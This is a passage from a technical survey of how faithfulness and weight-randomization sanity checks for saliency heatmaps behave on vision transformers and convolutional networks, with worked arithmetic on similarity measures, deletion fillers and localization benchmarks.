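The gradient depends only on the filter and on which of the nine nearby responses are positive. The pixel's brightness does not appear on the right-hand side. In an area of even brightness, all nine responses have the same sign, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some responses can be positive and others negative, and the gradient then takes different values.

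A single row of pixels shows the effect. In this example, the filter multiplies each pixel by 2, its left neighbor by 3 and its right neighbor by −4. The eight pixels below come from a longer row that is dark on the left and bright on the right.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter response | 1 | 1 | 1 | −15 | −7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
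| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −2 | −4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in the dark and bright areas and differs only around the edge. The three weights are arbitrary, though not every filter reveals every edge. If all three weights were positive, all the responses here would be positive and the gradient would be flat. But a real layer has many filters, and most edges will switch some of them on or off.

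A different filter would produce different values along the same edge, so the gradient map can change a lot in a randomization test while the outline stays in place. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper convolutional networks, but they derive it only for one layer.

### Weight randomization on vision transformers

Adebayo and colleagues tested no transformers. Their derivation does not apply directly to a standard ViT, which does not slide a small filter over the image and has no ReLU. Their empirical results also don't cover attention rollout or GAE, which did not exist in 2018.

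*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran the cascade on ViT-B/16. The maps that changed most, with similarities closest to zero, came from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and GAE, which multiplies attention weights by their positive gradients. LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimate the importance of image regions by hiding them in different combinations, kept a HOG similarity of about 0.86. This is probably because they give each region a single score and HOG compares edges. If the regions stay the same, their borders stay in the map even when all the scores change.

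However, the randomization left the query, key and value projections, layer normalization, the position embeddings and the starting vector of [CLS] at their trained values. GAE's attention weights therefore still came from trained projections, although the tokens entering those projections changed as the cascade reached lower layers. The test may understate how much GAE would change in a fully random network.

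The same paper also compared the backward computations, by measuring how differently two networks distribute credit over the possible paths from output to input. This distance separated trained from randomized networks even where their heatmaps remained similar, which shows that quite different computations can produce similar heatmaps.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) randomized the weights of ten randomly selected layers in ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. They measured change as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, so 0 means no change and 1 means no remaining correlation. The table shows the averages for three training runs, with 32 pet photographs for each. GradientSHAP is related to integrated gradients and uses random baselines. Feature permutation swaps patches between photographs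 and records the effect.

| Method | Change on ViT-B/16 | Change on ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.832 | 0.785 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.930 | 0.922 |
| Feature permutation | 0.929 | 0.880 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.693 | 0.571 |

All five maps changed considerably, and Grad-CAM changed least. On ViT-L/16, the Grad-CAM maps from before and after randomization still had an average absolute correlation of about 0.43. The results may differ between models partly because ViT-L has 24 blocks instead of 12, so the ten randomized layers are a smaller share of it.

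The Grad-CAM scores are less trustworthy than the others. Cedro and Chlebus computed these maps at the normalization before the last block's MLP. At that layer, the patch tokens of a [CLS] classifier receive no gradient, so only the gradient at [CLS] can set the channel weights. When they shuffled the input's pixels, the Grad-CAM maps of both ViTs changed so little that the distance rounded to zero, as expected if the maps were almost blank. The scores may therefore reflect an unsuitable layer more than Grad-CAM itself.

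### How a map can change and still score 1.000

The widest comparison of attention-based maps uses a very small model. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) built a transformer for medical images with about 0.25 million parameters, compared with about 86 million in ViT-B. The model has two blocks, no position embeddings and no [CLS] token, and it averages over patches to classify an image. Angelakis randomized all the model's parameters and compared six kinds of map on 28 images, four from each of seven datasets.

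The model's built-in map shows how much each patch adds to the class score. RISE repeatedly covers random parts of the image and scores each patch by the average class score when that patch is visible. Gradient attention rollout weights attention by gradients before multiplying it across layers. The last column gives the overlap between the top tenth of patches before and after randomization, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

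| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Measured by cosine similarity, the maps from gradient attention rollout and RISE appeared completely insensitive to the model's weights. However, rank correlation showed that the order of the patches before randomization was almost unrelated to the order afterward. Angelakis warns that cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores, and the arithmetic supports this.

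Suppose a saliency map gives four patches scores of 1.03, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.97, and randomizing the weights reverses the order to 0.97, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.03. The rank correlation between the two maps is −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.999. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the maps treated as vectors, and both vectors point in almost the same direction as a map with the same score everywhere.

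In general, let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the standard deviations of the two maps' scores, each divided by the map's mean, and let $r$ be the ordinary correlation between the maps. Then

$$\cos = \frac{1 + r\,c_1c_2}{\sqrt{(1+c_1^2)(1+c_2^2)}} .$$

If the scores vary little around their mean, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small and the cosine is close to 1 whatever $r$ is. For two equally flat maps with no correlation, a cosine that rounds to 1.000 means the scores vary by about 2 percent or less. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure in the study, has the same weakness because it treats each map as a probability distribution, and two nearly uniform distributions are always close. The divergence was 0.0000 for gradient attention rollout.

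The model's design probably contributes to the flatness. If gradient attention rollout adds an identity matrix in each layer, as GAE does, averaging over all the final patches gives every patch the same baseline score. The class score also depends on an average over 196 patches, so the gradient at each patch is small and the attention term adds only slight differences. The RISE maps are flat because every patch gets nearly the same average when random masks hardly affect the class score.

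The usual rescaling hides this flatness because it stretches differences of 2 percent across the whole color scale. Two maps with a cosine similarity of 1.000 can then look completely different.

The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. The table does not support Angelakis's claim that integrated gradients is the most clearly sensitive to the weights by all four measures. After randomization, integrated gradients kept more of its top patches than every other method except attention rollout. This agrees with results on convolutional networks, where multiplying by the input preserved part of the original map. Attention rollout kept the most, about a quarter of its top patches. The test used few images and a small model, so rollout may not behave the same way on DINOv2 or CLIP.

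### Where tests are missing

Most other tests on transformers come from researchers checking their own method. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, modified the architecture so that the class score is a sum of contributions from separate patches. In the cascading randomization test, the absolute correlations between the model's original built-in maps and those produced after randomization fell below 0.5 once the classifier was randomized, then leveled off. These maps require the modified architecture, so the result does not apply to heatmaps for a standard ViT.

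Two other studies judge the outcome by eye, although the test was supposed to replace visual judgment. *T-TAME* (2024), which trains a small additional network to draw heatmaps, runs the cascade on ViT-B/16 and shows that the maps deteriorate, but gives no similarity scores. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) does the same on a small DeiT, but randomizes only the linear layers in the attention modules. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) presents a method for both convolutional networks and ViTs, but illustrates its randomization tests on VGG-19, a convolutional network.

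These transformer studies randomize weights, not training labels, so they do not show how the maps would change if a ViT had memorized random labels. Scores for the plain attention map of a large pretrained ViT are also hard to find, although this map is one of the most common heatmaps.

Testing the attention map would require a baseline for the similarity between unrelated maps. Freshly initialized query and key weights are usually small, so the scaled scores are close to zero and the softmax gives all tokens similar weights. This makes a random network's attention map nearly flat, with a relative spread of perhaps 0.1. If the trained map has sharp peaks and a spread of 1, the formula above gives a cosine similarity of about 0.70 even when the two maps are uncorrelated. A researcher who expected unrelated maps to score zero would wrongly conclude that randomization had left the attention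 map largely unchanged. Rank correlation avoids this problem, and comparing maps for unrelated images, as in the chest X-ray study, would show how much similarity to expect from the method alone.

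## Does a randomization test show whether a map is right?

If a heatmap barely changes when someone randomizes the model's weights, the heatmap seems to have little to do with what the model learned. Several research groups accept this reasoning but dispute the conclusions people draw from the test. They have found that a map from a sound method can fail the test and that pure noise can get an excellent score.

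### Signs and shared zeros

The dispute over the randomization test began before the test had its final form. An early workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that explanations were similar for random and trained networks. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, a method they had helped invent. They attributed the similarity to the way the explanations were compared, which ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that could only score zero.

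With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the weights. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST digit image is black. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps and the other pixels have unrelated positive scores. The rank correlation between the maps is then about

$$\frac{3p}{1+p+p^2}.$$

This is 0.86 for $p=0.5$ and 0.98 for $p=0.8$, so two maps with nothing in common except the black background look almost identical.

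When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the nonzero pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomized the output layer. It stayed there because integrated gradients multiplies by the input, and multiplying an image by two different random vectors gives two results with a correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero, even with the black pixels included.

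Integrated gradients passes the randomization test if the map shows positive and negative scores in different colors, but does much worse if the map shows only their size. Sundararajan and Taly concede that people look at the picture, not the numbers, and that a carelessly made picture can lose information the numbers contain. They also point out that the sum of the scores approached zero as they randomized the network, and that rescaling hides this change.

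Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the multiplication using an Inception network. Without it, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and randomized maps was almost half as high. They recommend drawing the map with and without the multiplication to see how much of its structure comes from the image.

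Some recent randomization tests on transformers still discard signs. Cedro and Chlebus, as well as Jeanneret and colleagues, used absolute correlations, which would show no change if randomization exactly reversed a map, turning all the evidence for the class into evidence against it.

### Images with more than one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test's outcome also depends on the task. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else in the image. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights. ImageNet photographs, which usually center on one object, may have the same problem.

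They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit, and both reached 99 percent accuracy. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from the random network's.

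A harder version used pairs of small ImageNet pictures placed side by side, one from each of two groups of five classes. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group, so an espresso beside a baboon was labelled "espresso" whichever side it was on. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77 percent accuracy. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for the same network before fine-tuning covered both pictures. Plain gradients gave the same result.

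Training can therefore affect guided backpropagation maps. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and report no similarity scores. Their result also doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph of one object, where the map may look the same whatever the network has learned about that object. It doesn't show that the maps are class-specific either. Selvaraju and colleagues had found nearly identical guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" in one network. That network had learned to recognize both animals, whereas the fine-tuned ResNet-18 had learned to ignore the baboon. Guided backpropagation may show which objects a network has features for, but not which of those features support the chosen class.

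Yona and Greenfeld conclude that if both methods pass the randomization test once the task is suitable, the test is too weak to help anyone choose between them.

### Why noise gets a good score

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) tested saliency methods on three convolutional networks. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation (LRP) did clearly better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, but did worse than them in the randomization test.

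The conflict alone doesn't show which test is flawed. Objects in ImageNet photographs are usually prominent, so a simple edge detector might also score fairly well on a test that blurs the regions it marks. The comparison included no edge detector as a control. Binder and colleagues' case against the randomization test rests more on their analysis of how that test works.

SSIM compares two maps $A$ and $B$ window by window. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the variances of the two maps' scores inside a window, and $s$ their covariance. The score is

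$$\mathrm{SSIM}=M\cdot\frac{2s+C}{v_A+v_B+C},$$

where $M$ compares the two average scores and equals 1 when they are the same, and $C$ is a small constant. The randomization test rewards low scores. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and variances and a covariance that is not negative, the score is lowest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most

$$\frac{C}{v_A+v_B+C}.$$

A method that outputs random noise gets a nearly perfect result on a randomization test, because noise has an expected covariance of zero with any map computed independently of it.

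For scores between 0 and 1, $C$ is often set to 0.0009. Suppose both maps have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.2, so each variance is 0.04. If the maps are independent noise, the SSIM is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. If the method produces a meaningful map that keeps a correlation of 0.5 after randomization, the covariance is 0.02 and the SSIM is 0.0409/0.0809, or about 0.51. The noise therefore looks far more sensitive to the weights than the meaningful map does. This fits the near-zero similarities that Adebayo and colleagues found between heatmaps and random noise.

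Switching to rank correlation or to the mean squared difference between normalized maps does not help, because Binder and colleagues prove the same result for both measures.

Real methods are not pure noise, but gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that they statistically resemble it. Suppose a map is the sum of a meaningful part and unrelated noise. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of each part. If the meaningful part keeps a correlation of $\rho$ after randomization, the whole map keeps only

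$$r=\rho\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

With $\rho=0.8$, a map without noise keeps a correlation of 0.8, while a map whose noise has four times the variance of its signal keeps 0.16. The noisy method scores much better on the test, even though the signal in both maps depends on the weights to the same degree.

### What randomizing the top layers leaves in place

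The network still contains trained features until the cascade reaches the lowest layers. Binder and colleagues write the partly randomized network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the random upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, $g(\phi(x))$ cannot respond to it either. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more similar.

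They show this by randomizing everything above layer 12 in a VGG-16 network. In LRP maps for photographs that included a fish and a golf ball, the outlines of the fish, ball and flagstick remained visible with five sets of random weights. The grass and the surface of a lake scored low before and after randomization. *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, a 2025 paper on another attribution method, reports a similar pattern on VGG-16, in which the structure of objects disappeared before the low-level edges did.

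Strong activations also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron with new random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and two groups of inputs. Every input in the large group $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as big as every input in the small group $X_S$. If the large inputs together contribute a positive amount, the probability that the small inputs contribute at least as much is no more than

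$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right).$$

For 10 large inputs and 90 small ones with $K=10$, this is about 9 percent. The neuron's output is random, but the trained layers below it largely determine which inputs dominate. The proof covers one neuron, and the VGG-16 maps suggest that the effect extends to whole networks.

Adebayo and colleagues had made a similar conjecture in their workshop paper, that lower-level features dominate the explanations, but they treated this as a weakness of the explanation methods. On Binder and colleagues' account, this dominance partly reflects the randomized network accurately.

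### Skip connections in every block

Randomizing a layer does not change what its skip connection (another name for a residual connection) carries past it. Near a given image, the model's output is then roughly

$$f(x)\approx A(x;\theta_R)+B(x),$$

where only $A$ depends on the randomized weights $\theta_R$. When Binder and colleagues randomized single convolutional layers in a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained significantly correlated with the original ones. With one layer in the last stage randomized, the LRP maps also barely changed. The part of the relevance that flowed through the skip connection was practically the same as before, and the part that flowed through the random weights changed a lot. A map that changed completely would have been wrong, because much of the computation was still the same.

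This matters even more for vision transformers, where every block has two skip connections. Suppose someone randomizes the top six blocks of a ViT-B. The [CLS] vector still contains information from the first six, and the random blocks make 12 additions to it. If each addition points in a random direction and is a tenth as long as the vector, the final vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.94 with the vector that left block 6. How much of the earlier vector remains depends on the size of the new weights, so two studies with different initializations can get different results from the same method.

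The classifier is random by this stage of the cascade, so its logits no longer predict the class. But they still depend on a [CLS] vector that contains information from particular patches, and a faithful map should continue to show those patches.

By contrast, randomizing the last block's query and key weights immediately changes the usual attention map, even though the [CLS] vector may change very little. A large change in this map can therefore exaggerate the change in the model.

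Attention rollout has the opposite problem, because new upper weights can hardly alter the result if repeated averaging has already made the rows alike in the lower layers. Suppose the attention matrix in each of the lower six layers has a Dobrushin coefficient of 0.5. Randomizing the upper six layers can then move at most 18 percent of the map's total weight, by the bound that Biccari and colleagues derived. An LRP map and a rollout map could therefore get the same similarity score for different reasons. The LRP map would be similar because the model still uses the same patches, and the rollout map because it hardly depends on the upper layers.

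### Revised tests

Binder and colleagues suggest measuring change only in the part of the explanation that does not pass through skip connections, or only at pixels to which the trained lower layers respond. They admit that both fixes have to be tailored to each architecture, so the test would no longer work the same way for every model. They also suggest randomizing from the input upward, which destroys the trained low-level features first.

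Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomized the layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 from the bottom up. Accuracy fell to chance after the first randomized layer, as it did from the top down. But the maps changed more quickly from the bottom up, including those from guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected from the top down. The differences between methods also shrank, but their ranking changed only slightly.

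The same researchers propose two new tests. One, the smooth version, averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, to reduce noise. As expected, gradient methods did worse on this test, and guided backpropagation hardly changed. However, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains a small part of the gap, or this kind of averaging leaves much of the noise in place.

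The efficient version randomizes the whole network at once and does not compare the maps directly. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. If $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map after randomization, the result is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

A positive value means that the map became more disordered, as it should when randomization has destroyed what the model learned. This avoids the problem with noise, since a map that is random both before and after gets a score near zero. But a histogram doesn't record where the scores are in the image. If randomization moved every highlighted patch from the dog to the background but kept the same set of scores, the entropy would not change and the method would appear insensitive to the weights.

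The efficient test ranks methods very differently from the original. Guided backpropagation moves ahead of plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Random maps, which Hedström and colleagues included as a control, usually rank lower than in the original test. In some settings, though, they still narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test should give stable results when the image or model is disturbed slightly, and different results when it is disturbed severely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 combinations of data, network and explanation methods. In every combination, at least one of the two new tests scored higher, though once by only 0.001, and neither scored above 0.74.

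All these results are for convolutional networks, and such tests on vision transformers are still rare. Angelakis avoided the question of layer order by randomizing a whole transformer at once, but used similarity measures that give better scores to noisy or flat maps.

*Playing the Network Backward* changes the test more radically by comparing backward paths instead of heatmaps. It uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions over paths are identical and 1 when they have no path in common. Suppose two paths lead to the same pixel, and the trained network sends all the credit along one while the random network sends it all along the other. The heatmaps are identical, but the distance is 1. This comparison can show that a method responds to the weights internally, but it doesn't help a person who sees only the heatmap, where the difference isn't visible.

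### What a pass or a failure establishes

A total failure on the test is still informative, because a method that always gives the same map for two networks that behave differently can't show what either network learned. An edge detector, for example, fails this way on every image. None of the objections to the test affects this argument, and Binder and colleagues explicitly accept it.

Few real methods produce maps that are completely unaffected by randomizing the model's weights. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods, including guided backpropagation, and the maps from all of them changed to some degree. But guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map for the trained and random networks that estimated age from bone X-rays, and clearly different maps for the espresso and the baboon. A researcher relying on a method therefore has to test it on their own model and images, keeping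 the signs of the attribution values and using maps for unrelated images as a control.

Passing a randomization test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A program could seed a random number generator with the model's weights and draw the noise as a heatmap. The heatmap would pass because it would change completely whenever any weight changed, but it would explain nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomization tests necessary but not sufficient.

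Among methods that pass, a larger change does not necessarily mean a better method. If the maps before and after randomization have a similarity of 0.2 for one method and 0.5 for another, the first may follow the weights more closely, or it may be noisier or miss what the skip connections preserved. Binder and colleagues recommend using the score only to decide whether randomization has an effect. The test also cannot show whether the trained model needed the highlighted patches, because it compares that model with a randomized one that nobody would use. Testing that need requires removing the patches and measuring how the output changes.

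## Which heatmaps for vision transformers are faithful, and how is that measured?

Researchers test whether a model needed the patches a heatmap highlights by removing them and measuring how far the class score falls. But whatever replaces the removed patches can affect the result. Other measures compare the heatmap with an object's outline or with separate estimates of each region's contribution, but these comparisons can also mislead. Several studies from 2026 use such measures to compare many heatmap methods, and their rankings often conflict.

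### What replaces a removed patch

The class score can fall after a deletion because the model has lost evidence it needed or because the altered image is unlike anything in its training data. If the second effect is strong, the order of removal hardly matters. Suppose the score drops from 0.9 to 0.1 by the time 5 percent of the image is black, and then stays there. Every heatmap, including a random one, then gets an area under the deletion curve of about 0.12.

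A filler can also remove too little of the original image. The painted-over snow in the husky photograph still looked like snow. Similarly, blurring a small dark spot leaves a larger, fainter one.

Blocking attention to a patch's token removes the patch without any filler. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled score between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $m_j$ is 0 for a removed patch and 1 for any other token, the attention weights become

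$$a_{ij}=\frac{m_j\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k m_k\exp(s_{ik})}.$$

No token then receives anything from the removed patch, and the removal adds no false edges or colors to the image. However, the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. In the earlier three-patch example, the weights were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the first patch, the other two get 0.73 and 0.27, so the second patch's weight roughly triples. Convolutional networks have no attention to block, so researchers usually change pixels instead when comparing the two kinds of model.

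*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested four kinds of removal on breast MRI scans. The classifier uses a DINOv3 vision transformer to encode each slice of a scan and a second transformer to combine the slices. It classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and got 57 percent of the 116 test scans right. The table gives deletion areas (lower is better). The black and white fillers were more extreme than any value in the test scans.

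| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM beat random order by only 0.008 with black filler, but by 0.176 with blocked attention. The same change took HiResCAM from slightly worse than random to clearly better.

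The study concludes that rankings depend strongly on the kind of removal. The top of the table depended on it less, as the same two methods led every time, with overlapping confidence intervals. The filler mainly affected whether the test could distinguish a useful heatmap from a random one. The area under a deletion curve therefore means little without the area for random order on the same model with the same filler.

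The study's other warning is that the deletion test favors heatmaps made for the class whose score it tracks. To even the comparison, the researchers averaged each gradient method's maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. With blocked attention, the area rose from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM and from 0.336 to 0.409 for gradient attention rollout. Last-layer attention and ordinary rollout, which never use the class, scored 0.407 and 0.413. Class information therefore seems to explain much of the gradient methods' lead, although taking absolute values may also have made their maps worse.

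Small differences between scores in this study warrant caution because it lists the deletion area of GMAR, which uses gradients to weight attention heads, as 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another for what appears to be the same test.

Some methods optimize the quantity that the insertion test measures. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into 64 regions and searches for a small set that keeps the class score high when a baseline image replaces everything else. The insertion test plots that score as regions appear. A good insertion result shows that the search worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the regions explain the model's behavior on the intact photograph. Repeating the test with a baseline image that the search never used would be more convincing.

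### Agreement with object outlines

Nishankar and colleagues used two measures of localization, which need no filler, in a controlled benchmark of 13 methods. They ran the methods on ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six transformers of other designs, using the same 1,000 photographs for all eight models. The photographs came from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines.

In the Pointing Game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest pixel lies inside the box around the object. The boxes cover 59 percent of the image on average, and random points scored 0.61. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on three of the transformers.

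The stricter measure is the share of the heatmap's total score that falls inside the exact outline. A random map gets about 0.18. Grad-CAM's three perfect results fell to 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60, and no method scored above 0.60 on any model. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, tied with or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models.

The ViT-B/16 results show how much the choice of measure can matter. The stricter measure was computed only for Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and some of the gradient methods.

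| Method on ViT-B/16 | Pointing Game (chance 0.61) | Share inside outline (chance 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.87 | |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | |
| RISE | 0.73 | |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Grad-CAM++ did worse than a random point in the Pointing Game but beat SmoothGrad on the stricter measure. Its highest-valued pixel was often off the object even though much of the map was on it.

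Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, which makes these tests easier. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) included as a control a soft-edged spot fixed at the center of the heatmap, regardless of the image or the model. This control beat every real method on two other measures of overlap with the object.

Even an exact outline of the diseased area doesn't show what a classifier relied on. In their study of model size, Cedro and Chlebus tested heatmaps on chest X-rays where experts had outlined a collapsed lung. They selected each heatmap's highest-scoring pixels, as many as the outline contained, and calculated the share that fell inside it. For ViT-B/16, no method scored above 0.026, although the classifier separated sick from healthy patients fairly well (an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance). The model may have used other parts of the X-ray, or the heatmaps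 may have been wrong, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The outlines also cover only 1.4 percent of the image on average, so a heatmap that is slightly off can miss them entirely.

### Do larger models give better-localized maps?

Cedro and Chlebus trained or fine-tuned 11 models, including ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, on three datasets and applied five heatmap methods. They ran 90 statistical tests of whether model size affected localization. The largest model in a family did significantly better than the others in 11 tests. In another 31, the difference was significant but a smaller model matched or beat the largest. The other 48 found no significant difference. Most of the effects were small.

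On pet photographs, for example, integrated gradients scored 0.350 on ViT-B and 0.328 on ViT-L. A random map would score about 0.297, the average share of the image that the animal covers. Both models classified the pets almost perfectly, so a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have better-localized heatmaps. But this is weak evidence about vision transformers in general, because it covers only two pretrained models and their heatmaps scored close to chance. It also doesn't show whether larger models have less faithful maps.

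### Faithfulness correlation

Faithfulness correlation compares scores with effects directly. It hides a random set of pixels $S$, adds up their heatmap scores $h_i$ and records how much the output falls. After many such sets, it computes

$$\mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}h_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Big),$$

where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image without those pixels. A faithful map should have a high correlation, because hiding pixels with high scores should do more damage.

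In the controlled benchmark, every method and model had an average correlation between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues hid 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image, so the output may have barely changed. They also drew only 20 sets of pixels per image. With so few, the correlation between two unrelated quantities varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19}=0.23$. The spread they observed between images was also about 0.23, so the correlation for a single image is practically noise.

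Averages are more reliable. Over 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 0.007, and an average of 0.085 would be hard to attribute to chance. The HiLRP study reports the same range of averages but lists a sample of 100 images for its full comparison, which would raise the standard error to 0.023. Either way, a test found no evidence that the methods kept a consistent order across the eight models (p = 0.57). Hiding larger regions and taking more draws per image might make the measure more useful.

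A related measure, the faithfulness estimate, hides pixels in groups of 448. It separated the methods somewhat better, but Grad-CAM's score dropped from 0.229 on ResNet-50 to −0.093 on the transformer MaxViT-S.

### Agreement with Shapley values

Shapley values, from the economic method compared with integrated gradients earlier, average a region's effect over every order in which the regions could appear. This avoids undervaluing duplicated evidence, which happens when regions are removed one at a time. In the invented husky example, each snow patch adds 0.70 to the "wolf" score if it appears before the other patch and 0.10 if it appears after, so each gets 0.40. The face and body get zero, and the four values add up to the full difference of 0.80.

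An image with many regions has too many possible orders to try, so the HiLRP study sampled 64 for each of 50 images. It then measured the rank correlation between each heatmap and the resulting values. The uncertainty is about ±0.06.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
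| Integrated gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Gradient | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |

The results for HiLRP and Grad-CAM were too close to tell apart on Swin and PVT-v2, but Grad-CAM nearly failed on EfficientViT. None of the three models is a standard ViT. Shapley values have the filler problem too, because estimating them requires running the model on images with missing regions. They also depend on how the image is divided into regions.

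### HiLRP and transfer between architectures

HiLRP is a form of relevance propagation for transformers whose patch grid changes from stage to stage. It covers steps such as merging neighboring patches, for which AttnLRP has no rules. Nishankar and colleagues argue that all the attention and merging steps in these transformers consist of four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two computed quantities, normalization or gating, and rearrangement. They give each kind one rule and treat the attention weights as fixed during the backward pass.

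The evaluation compares HiLRP with 14 other methods on 10 architectures. The table gives some of the Pointing Game scores. The last two columns give the total relevance that reaches the pixels, divided by the class logit, so a value of 1 means that no relevance is lost or added. "Extended AttnLRP" is AttnLRP with ordinary gradients wherever AttnLRP has no rule.

| Model | Grad-CAM | Extended AttnLRP | HiLRP | Relevance total, extended AttnLRP | Relevance total, HiLRP |
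|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

HiLRP is the most consistent method on these models, but on the plain ViT-B it scored 0.70, below AttnLRP (0.78) and Grad-CAM (0.93).

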